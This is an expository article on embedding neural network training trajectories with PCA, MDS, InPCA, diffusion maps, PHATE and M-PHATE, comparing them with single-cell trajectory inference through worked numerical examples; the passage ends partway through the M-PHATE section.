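# Manifold embeddings of neural network training, from single-cell PHATE to intensive PCA and essential dynamics

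## What is being embedded when a training run is drawn as a map?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, the network makes predictions on example data, a formula scores how wrong they are, and an algorithm shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers this score, called the loss. One pass through the training data is an epoch, and a run may last hundreds of epochs. Researchers usually save copies of the weights along the way, called checkpoints. The checkpoints of one run, in order, make up its training trajectory. Even a small image classifier can have 50,000 weights, so its trajectory has too many dimensions to plot directly. An embedding gives each high-dimensional point a few coordinates, usually two or three, chosen to preserve some of the distances or neighbourhoods among the points.

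Several of the embedding methods now in use on neural networks grew up in biology, where the problem is harder.

### Cells measured once, networks saved many times

Biologists who study development want to know how a stem cell turns into another type of cell, such as a neuron. Single-cell RNA sequencing counts the RNA messages from thousands of genes in one cell. These counts make up the cell's gene-expression profile, and biologists can calculate the distance between two cells from their profiles. Sequencing breaks the cell open, so they can't sequence the same cell again later. Instead, they sequence many cells at different stages of development and line them up by similarity. *The Human Cell Atlas*, the plan for a catalogue of human cell types, compares this to working out the lifts and trails on a mountain from snapshots of where the skiers are.

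A cell's place along the inferred path is its pseudotime. Hundreds of methods estimate it, but Fang, Gorin and Pachter (2025) complain in *Trajectory inference from single-cell genomics data with a process time model* that the word has no agreed meaning. When they ran the usual procedure on simulated cells from four separate clusters, with no development in the data, they still got a superficially plausible developmental path. In real data, the inferred path also shifts with the choice of starting cell and with how densely the cells sample the process, according to the review *Computational blueprints for cell fate programming*.

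Chen, Guillaume-Gentil and colleagues partly solved this problem in *Live-seq enables temporal transcriptomic recording of single cells* (2022) by using a microscopic probe to draw about a picolitre of fluid out of living cells. They could then sequence the same immune cell before and after exposing it to a bacterial molecule that provokes inflammation. Between 85 and 89 percent of the cells survived the sampling.

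Training a network avoids these problems because saving a checkpoint does not disturb the network, the copy of the weights is complete, and the step number fixes its place in the order. A researcher can also run the same copy on new inputs a year later, whereas a biologist cannot run new tests on a cell from a year earlier.

An embedding of a training run does not have to recover the order of events, so researchers use it for other purposes. In *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023) compared networks trained in 2,296 different configurations to see whether they follow the same path. In *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) started from the observation that cells of one type pass through the same stages although no two cells are alike. They looked for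 sharp bends in the path of a small language model as possible signs that one stage had ended and another begun. In *Visualizing the PHATE of Neural Networks*, Gigante, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2019) wanted to watch the parts of a single network form groups.

The ordering problem returns once there are two runs to compare, because networks learn at different speeds and step 5,000 of one need not correspond to step 5,000 of the other. Mao and colleagues give an extreme example in which the second trajectory is the first with only every second checkpoint kept. Both follow the same path, but a step-by-step comparison gives a nonzero distance between them. They instead match models by progress, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how far a model has moved from uniform guessing towards perfect answers. Progress serves the same purpose as pseudotime, but has an explicit formula.

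Fang and colleagues' false path is less of a concern here, because a training run does move from each checkpoint to the next. But the shape of the map is suspect, since a bend or gap could come from either the network or the embedding method.

### What one dot stands for

Before drawing a map, a researcher has to decide what each dot represents and which numbers describe it. Researchers studying training runs mostly choose among four options, which suit different questions.

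In Gigante and colleagues' map, each dot is one hidden unit at one epoch. Hidden units are in the layers between the input and the output, and each takes in numbers from the layer before and puts out a single number, its activation. For their first demonstration, they trained a network with three hidden layers of 64 units each for 300 epochs on images of handwritten digits, which gives 57,600 dots. They describe each unit by its list of activations on a fixed set of inputs. These lists all have the same length, so a unit from the first layer can sit next to one from the third that responds to the same digits. Lists of weights would differ in length, because a first-layer unit has 784 incoming weights, one per pixel, while a second-layer unit has 64. The map shows how units group and regroup, but each dot is a unit rather than a whole network, so comparing two runs means comparing two whole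 sets of dots.

In Mao and colleagues' maps, each dot is an entire network at one checkpoint, described by the probability it gives to every possible label for every image in a fixed set. Because these coordinates refer only to images and labels, networks of different designs can be placed in the same space, including models with 0.3 million and 43.9 million weights. The map does not show how a network reaches its predictions, so two networks that make identical predictions by different internal routes appear as the same dot. Hoogland and colleagues made a similar choice for their language model, but used its raw outputs instead of probabilities.

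The most literal option is to use the weights themselves. Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2026) did this in *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics*, with a digit classifier of roughly 50,000 weights. They needed the weights because they wanted to know whether two copies of a network drift apart exponentially during training when their starting weights differ by no more than a hundred-millionth.

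Weights work much less well for comparing separate runs. Networks with different architectures have different numbers and arrangements of weights, so there is no common space to put them in. Even networks with the same architecture are awkward to compare, because the hidden units within a layer have no natural order. Renumbering all 64 units, along with their connections, moves the dot but leaves every prediction unchanged. The distance between the weights of two independent runs therefore reflects both real differences and arbitrary numbering.

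Summaries of the weights avoid some of these problems. *Topological Dynamics Under Non-Stationary Supervision* (2026) reduces one layer to six numbers describing the connected pieces and loops in its weights, so that runs from several random starting points can be shown on one plot. The plot is descriptive, and the study's tests of early prediction do not use it.

In the fourth option, the dots are pieces of text. *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) plots tokens (words or fragments of words) in their contexts. Each token has 16 susceptibilities, one for each of the model's attention heads, which are the components that move information between positions in the text. Each susceptibility measures how a head is involved in predicting the token. The paper compares tokens to cells and susceptibilities to gene expression. Such a map shows which kinds of text the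 model handles similarly, and a series of maps shows these kinds separating over training. A model with a different number of heads would have a different number of susceptibilities per token. Wang and colleagues compare four models that have the same architecture but started from different random weights.

*Visualizing probabilistic models* (Quinn, Clement and colleagues, 2018) had already used dots to represent data. It plotted 10,000 test images, placing each by the probabilities that a digit classifier gave it. The images formed one cloud before training and had split into ten clusters, one per digit, by epoch 2,000. Mao and colleagues' maps use the same raw material, a table of each network's predictions for each image, but each dot represents a network instead of an image.

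### From distances to a picture

Most of the methods work from a distance matrix, a table of the distances between all pairs of points, with one row per point. For 200 checkpoints it has 200 × 200 entries, however many weights the network has. A point's nearest neighbours are the few other points with the smallest entries in its row.

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the standard starting place. It finds the direction in which the points spread out most, then the direction at right angles to the first that has most of the remaining spread, and so on. In symbols: put the checkpoints in the rows of a matrix and subtract each column's mean to get $M$. The axes are the eigenvectors $v_i$ of $M^T M$, the positions of the checkpoints along axis $i$ are $M v_i$, and the eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is proportional to the spread along that axis. The share

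$$\frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}$$

is the axis's explained variance. In Hoogland and colleagues' language model the first three axes explain 56, 15 and 7 percent, so a three-dimensional plot misses about a fifth of the variance. A high figure means that the points lie close to a flat, low-dimensional surface. It does not mean that the axes stand for anything, and Hoogland and colleagues warn that theirs may have no direct interpretation.

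Multidimensional scaling (MDS) needs only the distances. The classical version squares them to get a matrix $D^{(2)}$ and computes

$$W = -\tfrac{1}{2}\, J D^{(2)} J,$$

where $J$ subtracts the mean from every row and column. A point's coordinate on axis $i$ is then its entry in the $i$-th eigenvector of $W$, times the square root of the eigenvalue. If the distances are ordinary straight-line ones, $W$ equals $M M^T$ and the picture is the same as PCA's.

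MDS is useful because it can start from any table of distances. Suppose the first and second of three checkpoints are 3 apart, and the second and third are 4 apart. If the first and third are 5 apart, MDS draws a right-angled triangle. If they are 7 apart, it draws a straight line and needs only one axis. If they are 8 apart, no arrangement of points on paper can match the distances, and $W$ has a negative eigenvalue. Classical MDS discards the corresponding axis. Intensive PCA (InPCA), the method of Quinn and Mao, keeps it and subtracts its contribution from the squared distance. Another variant, metric MDS, adjusts the positions of the points until the distances in the picture match the table as closely as possible. It is the last step of PHATE, an embedding method from single-cell biology.

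Jiménez-González and colleagues used classical MDS to reduce a path through 50,000 dimensions to one number per epoch. The resulting curve is smooth at a low learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) and jagged at a high one, so a single dimension evidently preserves some of the path's character.

Isomap, t-SNE and UMAP are common alternatives. Isomap measures the distance between two points along the shortest path through neighbouring points, then applies MDS to those distances. t-SNE keeps each point near its close neighbours but largely doesn't preserve long distances. UMAP links each point to its neighbours in a graph and lays out that graph, also favouring close neighbours over long distances.

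The effect of these priorities on a picture is easy to see when the data's true structure is known. In *Visualizing Structure and Transitions in High-Dimensional Biological Data*, Moon, van Dijk and colleagues (2019) made an artificial branching tree in 60 dimensions. PCA blurred the finer branches, while t-SNE broke the tree up and shuffled the pieces. Wang and colleagues chose UMAP partly for its speed, but they acknowledge that it does not preserve global structure and that it draws unevenly dense data as evenly dense. They limit their analysis to large-scale features that depend on which points are near one another.

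It is safer to measure the data behind an embedding than the embedding itself. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026), a study of the internal states of language models as they reason, uses its embeddings only for viewing and computes every metric on the original states. Mao and colleagues likewise base their analysis on the full distance matrix.

### Where the methods come from

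PHATE descends from diffusion maps, a method from applied mathematics. Coifman and Lafon (2006) argued in *Diffusion maps* that in many data sets the distance between far-apart points is meaningless, and that one should trust only the short distances and chain them together. Coifman later developed PHATE with Moon and colleagues, and they tested it on human embryonic stem cells sampled over 27 days. Gigante and Krishnaswamy, who were also on that team, applied PHATE to neural networks in the same year.

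InPCA comes from the physics of "sloppy" models, which have many parameters but whose predictions depend mostly on a few combinations of them. *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (2015) argues that the possible predictions of such a model therefore form a long, thin, rather flat ribbon, which is why PCA works so well on data from these systems. The flatness argument covers models with least-squares errors, and *Information geometry for multiparameter models* (2021) explains that probabilistic models in general need a different approach. Quinn and colleagues designed InPCA for these models and demonstrated it on a model of magnetism and the cosmic microwave background as well as on the digit classifier. James Sethna, a physicist at Cornell, worked on both Quinn's paper and Mao's.

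Hoogland and colleagues took their method and its name from molecular dynamics. In *Essential Dynamics of Proteins*, Amadei, Linssen and Berendsen (1993) simulated lysozyme, an enzyme from egg white, and applied PCA to the positions of its backbone atoms. Twenty of the 387 directions accounted for 90 percent of the motion. As Hayward (2023) notes in a review, essential dynamics is PCA; the name draws attention to the small subspace where most of the motion happens. Its use on networks differs somewhat, because Amadei and colleagues assumed a protein in equilibrium, fluctuating about an average shape, whereas a network in training is moving from one state to another.

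Diffusion methods and InPCA treat long distances differently. Coifman and Lafon saw little reason to preserve them, but Mao and colleagues chose InPCA because it preserves them. This matters for a training run because the distance from the random start to the finished network is often among the longest in the data. InPCA uses that distance directly, while a diffusion method has to build it up from the short steps in between.

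## How do diffusion maps and PHATE draw development from cells?

A diffusion map measures how far apart two cells are using random walks from cell to cell, in which steps to nearby cells are much more likely. Two cells count as close if walks starting from them end up spread over the data in much the same way. PHATE uses the same walks, but compares the results differently and reduces them to two or three dimensions.

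### The walk, step by step

Coifman and Lafon start with a kernel, a function that gives the similarity of every pair of cells. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel

$$k(x,y) = \exp\left(-\frac{\|x-y\|^2}{\varepsilon}\right),$$

where $\|x-y\|$ is the straight-line distance between two expression profiles and $\varepsilon$ sets the width of the kernel. Identical cells have a similarity of 1, and the value falls so fast with distance that only near neighbours matter much.

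Dividing each row of the kernel matrix by its sum turns the similarities into probabilities:

$$p(x,y) = \frac{k(x,y)}{\sum_z k(x,z)}.$$

The resulting table $P$ is called the transition matrix. Its entry $p(x,y)$ is the chance that a walker at $x$ will be at $y$ after one hop, and $p(x,x)$ is the chance of staying put. The power $P^t$ gives the chances after $t$ hops, written $p_t(x,y)$. The diffusion distance compares two rows of this table:

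$$D_t(x,y)^2 = \sum_u \frac{\big(p_t(x,u) - p_t(y,u)\big)^2}{\pi(u)}.$$

Here $\pi(u)$ is the share of time that an endless walk spends at cell $u$, which equals the row sum for $u$ divided by the total of all row sums. Dividing by $\pi(u)$ gives extra weight to differences at cells that the walk rarely visits.

The coordinates come from the eigenvectors of $P$. Each eigenvector $\psi_i$ assigns one number to every cell, scaled so that the squares of these numbers, weighted by $\pi$, add up to 1. The largest eigenvalue is always 1, and its eigenvector has the same value everywhere, so it is no use for telling cells apart. The diffusion map uses the rest and places cell $x$ at

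$$\big(\lambda_1^t\psi_1(x),\ \lambda_2^t\psi_2(x),\ \ldots\big).$$

The straight-line distance between two cells in this new space is exactly their diffusion distance. The remaining eigenvalues are smaller than 1, so raising them to the power $t$ shrinks the small ones nearly to zero, and a few coordinates are often enough to approximate this distance.

The number of hops sets the scale of the map. In Coifman and Lafon's example of 900 points in three clusters, most walkers were still in the cluster where they started after 8 hops. By 64 hops the two closest clusters had merged, and by 1,024 the starting point no longer affected where a walker ended up.

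Random walks also handle curved data. Suppose eleven cells lie along a horseshoe, each at distance 1 from the next, with the two tips 5 apart. With $\varepsilon = 1$, a direct jump between the tips has weight $e^{-25}$. The ten hops around the bend have weight $e^{-1}$ each, which multiply to $e^{-10}$, about three million times larger. Nearly all walks between the tips therefore follow the bend, whereas PCA relies on the straight-line distance across the opening.

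Isomap's shortest path also follows the bend, but one stray cell in the opening can create a false shortcut. The diffusion distance adds up all the paths of length $t$, and few of them pass through a single stray cell. When Coifman and Lafon added noise to a helix, it still appeared as a clean circle in the first two diffusion coordinates.

Uneven sampling is a separate problem. Random walkers stay longer where points are dense, so the plain method mixes up the shape of the data with the sampling density. When Coifman and Lafon mapped unevenly sampled curves, corners appeared where the points were crowded. They corrected this by estimating the density at each point by its row sum in the kernel matrix, and dividing $k(x,y)$ by the densities at $x$ and $y$ before normalising the rows. The same curves then came out as circles. In a training run, checkpoints saved at regular intervals crowd together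 wherever the network is changing slowly, so a corner in an uncorrected map could be due to the saving schedule.

### Three cells on a line

Take three cells, A, B and C, at positions 0, 1 and 3, with $\varepsilon = 1$. The similarity of A and B is $e^{-1}$, or about 0.37. For B and C it is $e^{-4}$, about 0.018, and for A and C it is $e^{-9}$, about 0.0001. Dividing by the row sums gives

$$P \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.7310 & 0.2689 & 0.0001 \\ 0.2654 & 0.7214 & 0.0132 \\ 0.0001 & 0.0180 & 0.9819 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P^2 \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.6057 & 0.3906 & 0.0037 \\ 0.3854 & 0.5920 & 0.0225 \\ 0.0050 & 0.0307 & 0.9644 \end{pmatrix}.$$

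A walker almost never gets from A to C in one hop. The chance is about forty times higher in two hops, and 96 percent of it comes from paths through B. The distances change as follows.

| Pair | Straight line | Diffusion distance, $t=1$ | $t=2$ | $t=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 1 | 1.08 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| B–C | 2 | 2.24 | 2.13 | 1.74 |
| A–C | 3 | 2.28 | 2.18 | 1.78 |

A and B quickly draw together because walkers pass easily between them, while C stays apart. After ten hops the map has effectively only two places. Diffusion distance also loses some information about the original spacing. On the line, C is 50 percent farther from A than from B, but in diffusion distance after two hops it is only 2 percent farther.

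After two hops, the coordinates place the three cells at a right angle, with B at the corner, although the cells lie on a straight line. The two useful eigenvalues are 0.976 and 0.459. The first coordinate is −0.61 for A, −0.55 for B and 1.56 for C, which separates C from the others. The second is −0.24, 0.25 and −0.01, which separates A from B.

Diffusion maps are hard to draw because their eigenvectors have to be at right angles (in the sense weighted by $\pi$), so each one brings in a new contrast, such as one branch against the rest. A tree with many branches therefore spreads over many coordinates, more than the two a page can show. As Gigante and colleagues put it, a diffusion map reduces data only to its intrinsic dimension, which may be much higher than two or three.

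### Diffusion maps on blood and embryo cells

In *Diffusion maps for high-dimensional single-cell analysis of differentiation data*, Haghverdi, Buettner and Theis (2015) applied the method to developing cells. They thought a random walk suited the subject because cells also move towards their mature state with some randomness.

They used the density correction because the mix of cells in a sample depends largely on which types researchers select and how fast cells divide at each stage. They also set the chance of staying at the same cell to zero, because it too reflects local density. They allowed for genes whose activity was too low to detect by treating every value between the detection limit and completely off as equally likely.

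The first test was a simulation with three pairs of genes. The two genes in each pair suppress each other, so every cell matures into one of four types. The diffusion map needed four coordinates to show this small tree. On 600 cells with no added noise, PCA gave results similar to the diffusion map's, but t-SNE broke up the continuous paths. The diffusion map did better than both on 1,800 noisy cells with one branch sampled much more heavily than the others. It drew all four branches at the same size, while PCA and t-SNE shrank the two rarer ones.

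The real data came from three earlier experiments. In 597 mouse blood cells of five types, the map showed stem cells splitting into two lines, one of which split again, as biologists already believed. In 429 cells from mouse embryos, it showed the inner cell mass separating from the future placenta tissue at about the 16-cell stage, then dividing into two groups at the late 32-cell stage. PCA and t-SNE left these splits unclear. But on 90 cells from human eggs and embryos, all three methods did about equally well, which Haghverdi and colleagues attributed to the small sample.

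They judged these results by eye, against branchings that were already known. The result for the blood data is the least secure, because the eigenvalues showed no clear gap between structure and noise and so could not be used to decide how many coordinates to keep. That map was plausible because it agreed with known biology. It also shows a continuous flow of cells but not which end came first.

### What PHATE changes

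PHATE replaces the kernel, the choice of $t$, the distance and the final drawing. In the kernel of Moon and colleagues, each cell has its own width, $\varepsilon_k(x)$, which is the distance from $x$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour:

$$K(x,y) = \tfrac12\exp\left[-\left(\frac{\|x-y\|}{\varepsilon_k(x)}\right)^{\alpha}\right] + \tfrac12\exp\left[-\left(\frac{\|x-y\|}{\varepsilon_k(y)}\right)^{\alpha}\right].$$

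The width is small in crowded regions and large in sparse ones, so a thinly sampled path between two cell types stays connected. The exponent $\alpha$ sets how sharply the similarity drops beyond that width. A Gaussian has $\alpha = 2$, and with a large width it would connect an isolated cell to much of the data. Moon and colleagues recommend a $k$ of around 5 and an $\alpha$ of about 10.

To choose $t$, PHATE looks at how many eigenvalues still matter after $t$ hops. It divides each $\lambda_i^t$ by the sum of them all to get a share $\eta_i(t)$, and computes the von Neumann entropy,

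$$H(t) = -\sum_i \eta_i(t)\,\ln \eta_i(t).$$

The entropy is high when many eigenvalues have similar shares, and zero when only one is left. It drops quickly at first, as the small eigenvalues shrink toward zero, and slowly afterwards. Moon and colleagues attribute the quick drop to the removal of noise and stop at the bend, or knee, in the curve. For each possible knee, their program fits one straight line to the curve before it and another to the curve after it, then keeps the knee with the smallest error.

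With the three cells and the Gaussian kernel, the entropy falls from 1.05 at $t=1$ to 0.74 at $t=5$, then takes until $t=100$ to fall to 0.27, so the knee is near $t=5$. By then the eigenvalue that separates A from B has shrunk to $0.459^5$, or 0.02, and the walk has nearly erased the difference between them. The eigenvalues can't show whether that difference was noise. The rule treats small, quickly fading differences as unimportant, which is reasonable for sequencing data with a lot of measurement error but less obviously so for a checkpoint, which is an exact copy of the network.

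### What the logarithm does

PHATE then compares the logarithms of the probabilities, in what Moon and colleagues call the potential distance:

$$V_t(x,y) = \sqrt{\sum_u \big(\ln p_t(x,u) - \ln p_t(y,u)\big)^2}.$$

Taking the logarithm turns ratios into differences. A change in probability from 0.01 to 0.02 then counts as much as one from 0.1 to 0.2, so faraway cells that a walker seldom reaches also affect the distance.

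In the three-cell example, a walker from A has a 0.0037 chance of being at C after two hops, and a walker from B has a 0.0225 chance. The difference is only 0.019 and makes up about half a percent of the squared diffusion distance between A and B. But the ratio is six to one, so when the distance is computed from the logarithms of the probabilities, C contributes about 90 percent of the squared distance. The logarithmic distance between A and B therefore mainly reflects that B is closer to C.

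The potential distances are 1.91 for A–B, 6.46 for B–C and 7.77 for A–C. C is now 20 percent farther from A than from B, compared with 2 percent under the diffusion distance and 50 percent on the straight line. The angle at B widens from about 89 degrees to about 128, so the line is still bent, but much less than under the diffusion distance.

Moon and colleagues show the same effect on a half circle. Plain diffusion distances bunch the points up towards the two ends, and taking logarithms prevents this. On a full circle, which has no ends, both versions give the same picture. A training run has two ends, its random start and its finished network, so the correction matters there. However, logarithms make the result depend heavily on very small probabilities, which is a good reason to smooth the data with enough hops before taking them.

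The last step, metric MDS, starts from the classical MDS layout and moves the points $\hat x_i$ to reduce the stress,

$$\frac{\sum_{i,j}\big(V_t(x_i,x_j) - \|\hat x_i - \hat x_j\|\big)^2}{\sum_{i,j} V_t(x_i,x_j)^2}.$$

For a two-dimensional picture, PCA and diffusion maps would leave out the third and later coordinates, while metric MDS spreads the unavoidable error across all the distances. Moon and colleagues accept some distortion between separate paths as long as a viewer can tell the paths apart, so it would be unwise to rely on the distance between two branches in a PHATE picture. For their cluster analysis, they used ten PHATE dimensions rather than two.

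### The embryoid-body experiment

The main biological test used human embryonic stem cells grown as embryoid bodies, floating clumps in which the cells begin to specialise roughly as they would in an early embryo. Moon and colleagues took samples every three days over 27 days and sequenced 31,161 cells. They discarded dead cells and those with unusually high or low RNA counts, leaving 16,825.

Without using the sampling dates, PHATE arranged the cells from early to late. The cells also spread out on the map over time, with those from days 18 to 27 the most spread out. Using 80 marker genes from earlier research, the team identified the main lineages on the map, along with three intermediate cell types that nobody had described: one that could become either neural crest or other neural cells, one developing toward gut-like tissue, and one developing toward heart muscle.

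Moon, van Dijk and colleagues tested two of the branches experimentally. They found surface proteins that marked the neural-crest branch and the heart branch, used them to sort live cells, and sequenced the sorted cells in bulk. They compared the activity of 1,213 genes that regulate other genes in these cells with their average activity in the matching branch. The correlations were 0.65 for one branch and 0.76 for the other.

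This is good evidence that the branches contain real, distinct kinds of cell, but weaker evidence about the paths between them, because nobody followed a cell along a branch. Cells that look intermediate could be developing into a mature type, or they could be a separate population that resembles the cells at both ends of the branch.

### How it compares with other methods

For a numerical comparison, Moon and colleagues needed data whose true shape they knew, so they simulated 50 data sets with clusters and 50 with branches, each containing 3,000 cells. They had fitted the simulation program's settings to the embryoid-body data. They then damaged the simulated data in four ways, at three levels each: deleting RNA counts, adding biological variation, removing cells and removing genes. This gave 24 comparisons, 12 for each kind of structure.

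DEMaP compares two sets of distances between pairs of cells. The first set is measured in the clean data, along the shortest path through neighbouring cells. The second is measured in a straight line across a two-dimensional picture made from the damaged data. The score is how well the two sets agree in rank order, so a method scores well if it keeps near cells near and far cells far despite the damage.

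PHATE had the highest score in 22 of the 24 comparisons against eleven other methods, all with their default settings. UMAP came second overall. On the clustered sets, PHATE beat every other method even when only 5 percent of the cells were left.

The result is strong, but the test suits PHATE. The team that built PHATE also designed the score, which measures how well straight-line distances on the page match distances along the data, and PHATE is designed to preserve that match. The test also allows only two dimensions, which puts diffusion maps at a disadvantage because their third and fourth coordinates may contain the missing branches. That limit is fair for choosing which picture to look at, but the result doesn't show that PHATE is better for an analysis that can use ten coordinates.

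### Kernel width, walk length and false bridges

All of these maps depend on their settings, especially the kernel width. According to Coifman and Lafon, the width $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ must be larger than the noise in the data, and a narrower kernel needs more points for the same precision. On a two-dimensional surface, halving $\varepsilon$ requires at least twice as many points.

Haghverdi and colleagues proposed a way to find a suitable kernel width from the data. As the kernel widens, each cell gains neighbours, and the rate of gain gives an estimate of the data's dimension at that scale. They chose widths at which this estimate peaks, but their simulated tree with 600 cells had two peaks. At the smaller width, the cells formed separate groups. They used the larger width, at which the groups joined into continuous branches. The choice of width therefore depended partly on whether they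 were looking for distinct types or gradual change. They also warn that there may be no single width that suits data with very uneven density or many sharp turns.

PHATE addresses that last problem by giving each cell its own width, and Moon and colleagues report that their pictures are not sensitive to the remaining settings. For mouse cells being turned back into stem cells, values of $t$ from 50 to 200 gave nearly identical maps. On simulated data, DEMaP scores barely changed with $k$, $t$ or $\alpha$, as long as $\alpha$ was no more than 10. The PHATE software sets $\alpha$ to 40 by default. Moon and colleagues also say they tuned the settings for their artificial tree to separate its branches more clearly, and tuned them slightly for many of the other pictures, but not for the numerical comparison.

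Later studies use different settings. *Analysis of the microglia transcriptome across the human lifespan*, a study of the brain's immune cells, kept the default $k$ of 5 and set $t$ automatically to 8, but replaced the logarithm with a square root. *DELVE*, which tests ways of selecting genes, used a $k$ of 30 and a $t$ of 10 for every picture. Fixing the settings in advance like this at least prevents anyone from adjusting them until the expected path appears.

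PHATE's more serious weakness is that it can draw a path across a gap in the data. In the three-cell example, with $k = 1$ and $\alpha = 10$, the similarity of B and C rises from the Gaussian's 0.018 to 0.18, because C's kernel width is set by the distance to its nearest neighbour, B. If C moves from position 3 to position 100, the similarity is still 0.18, whereas the Gaussian kernel would make it practically zero. Large clusters are fairly safe, because cells in a group of many more than $k$ have their nearest neighbours within it, but small groups and thinly sampled stretches are at risk.

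Moon and colleagues want the kernel to reach across sparse regions because cells may pass through a stage of development so quickly that the experiment catches few of them. They cut a small gap into their artificial tree to imitate this. They also tested PHATE on data made of separate clusters and found that, on average, it kept the clusters apart at least as well as t-SNE, UMAP and PCA did. This partly answers the objection for large clusters, but a thin bridge in a new data set could still be either a fast transition or an artefact. They also caution that the branch points their software suggests may not be real decision points.

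Haghverdi and colleagues worried about the opposite mistake of overlooking a real connection. They accept a trail of intermediate cells as a sign that two groups are connected, but point out that an abrupt, switch-like change would leave no trail. They think only a dedicated experiment can show whether the groups are connected in such cases.

Sampling times can expose some of these errors. *Multiplexed single-cell imaging reveals diverging subpopulations with distinct senescence phenotypes* describes cells that had stopped dividing after treatment with etoposide, a drug that damages DNA. The study used PHATE to plot the cells in three dimensions and another program, Slingshot, to fit paths through the plot. Some paths began to run backwards in time, and the researchers cut them off where they turned. Step numbers allow the same check on a single training run, but not on a bridge between two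 separate runs, because no network moved along it.

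## How does M-PHATE follow hidden units through training?

Moon and colleagues built PHATE for cells that can be measured only once, so it treats every dot as a separate object. In a training run, however, the same hidden unit appears at every saved epoch. M-PHATE, short for Multislice PHATE, therefore links each unit to its own earlier and later states before the random walk starts. (Multiscale PHATE is a different method.) Gigante and colleagues tried M-PHATE on an ordinary training run, on networks that forget old tasks when they learn new ones, and on networks that memorise their training data.

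### From activations to distances

M-PHATE starts from a table of activations indexed by epoch, hidden unit and input image. The entry $F_i^{(\tau)}(Y_k)$ is the activation of unit $i$ on image $Y_k$ after $\tau$ epochs of training. Each unit at each epoch is one point to embed, so the demonstration network, with 192 units and 300 epochs, gives 57,600 points. The set of images can be small. The example code in the *m-phate* package on PyPI uses ten images of each digit, so each point is a list of 100 numbers.

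The next step is to z-score each list, which means subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation:

$$T(\tau,i,k)=\frac{F_i^{(\tau)}(Y_k)-\mu_{\tau,i}}{s_{\tau,i}}.$$

Here $\mu_{\tau,i}$ and $s_{\tau,i}$ are the mean and standard deviation of unit $i$'s activations over all the images at epoch $\tau$. Gigante and colleagues subtract the mean because most of the variation in the raw table came from each unit's bias, the same constant it adds for every image. They divide by the standard deviation because the next layer's weights can magnify or shrink any activation, so its absolute size means little.

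After this step, the distance between two units depends only on the correlation $r$ between their activations. With $p$ images, the squared distance is $2p(1-r)$. Two units that respond to the images in the same proportions are at distance zero, even if one responds a hundred times more strongly. The drawback is that z-scoring magnifies the variations of a nearly constant unit to the same scale as those of the other units. A unit with constant output has no z-score, because its standard deviation is zero.

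### Two kernels and many zeros

Within one epoch, the similarity of units $i$ and $j$ is

$$K^{(\tau)}(i,j)=\exp\left[-\left(\frac{\|T(\tau,i)-T(\tau,j)\|}{\sigma_{\tau,i}}\right)^{\alpha}\right],$$

where $\sigma_{\tau,i}$ is PHATE's adaptive width, the distance to the $k$-th nearest neighbour, measured here within the epoch. Gigante and colleagues use $k=2$ and $\alpha=5$, which makes the similarity fall off quickly. A unit 1.2 times as far away as the second neighbour has a similarity of 0.08, and one twice as far away has practically none. Because the width adapts to each unit's surroundings, only relative distances matter. If all the units moved ten times closer together, their similarities would stay the same.

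A second kernel compares a unit with itself at another epoch $\upsilon$:

$$K^{(i)}(\tau,\upsilon)=\exp\left(-\frac{\|T(\tau,i)-T(\upsilon,i)\|^2}{\epsilon^2}\right).$$

The width $\epsilon$ is the same for the whole run. It is the average, over all units and epochs, of the distance from a unit's state to the 25th nearest of its own states at other epochs.

A fixed width preserves information about how fast a unit moves. Suppose the width $\epsilon$ is 5, and a unit moves a distance of 10 between two early epochs but only 1 between two late ones. The early pair has a similarity of $e^{-4}$, or 0.02, and the late pair has 0.96. An adaptive width could make the two steps look alike.

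The similarity between different units at different epochs is always zero. For two units, A and B, at two epochs, with the rows and columns in the order A1, B1, A2, B2, the matrix is

$$K=\begin{pmatrix}1&a_1&s_A&0\\ a_1&1&0&s_B\\ s_A&0&1&a_2\\ 0&s_B&a_2&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The blocks on the diagonal compare A with B within each epoch ($a_1$ and $a_2$). The other two blocks link each unit to itself across epochs ($s_A$ and $s_B$). In a larger network, the similarity of A to B can differ from that of B to A, because each unit has its own width. M-PHATE therefore averages the matrix with its transpose, $K'=\tfrac12(K+K^T)$, and normalises the rows to give a random walk, which PHATE uses to compute the embedding. Gigante and colleagues write PHATE's distance with logarithms, but they list the setting $\gamma=0$, which in the PHATE software replaces the logarithm with a square root.

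A walker can still get from A1 to B2 in two hops. If A and B are alike at epoch 1 ($a_1=0.8$) but not at epoch 2 ($a_2=0.1$), and both self-links are 0.5, the chance is about 9 percent. Most of that chance comes from walkers that switch to B at epoch 1, while the units are alike, and then move to epoch 2.

In the demonstration, each row of the matrix has at most 491 nonzero entries out of 57,600, with 192 for the units in the same epoch and 299 for the same unit at other epochs. PHATE still has to approximate the walk with 3,000 representative points, called landmarks.

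A reviewer for NeurIPS, which accepted the paper by Gigante and colleagues, found it "somewhat unsurprising" that the pictures mainly show movement through time, since the kernel sets direct links between different units at different epochs to zero. The objection is fair. The basic example in M-PHATE's documentation on PyPI embeds 50 points that move at random, and M-PHATE links each of them to its own past just as it would a hidden unit. A picture that runs neatly from early to late epochs is therefore no evidence that a network has learned anything, and the grouping of the units is more informative.

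### An ordinary training run

The demonstration network reached 96 percent accuracy on validation images, which were kept out of training. In its M-PHATE plot, the units take large steps in the early epochs and smaller ones as training stabilizes. In later epochs, units that respond most strongly to the same digit cluster, and units from different layers often sit side by side.

Gigante and colleagues compared this picture with those from diffusion maps, Isomap and t-SNE. They ran each method twice, once with the multislice kernel and once in its standard form, which ignores the unit and epoch each point comes from. Their main score is neighbourhood preservation, the share of a point's $k$ nearest neighbours in the original activations that are still among its $k$ nearest in the picture. These neighbours are either other units in the same epoch or the same unit at other epochs. The last column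 of the table gives the rank correlation between how fast the units move in the picture and how fast the validation loss changes.

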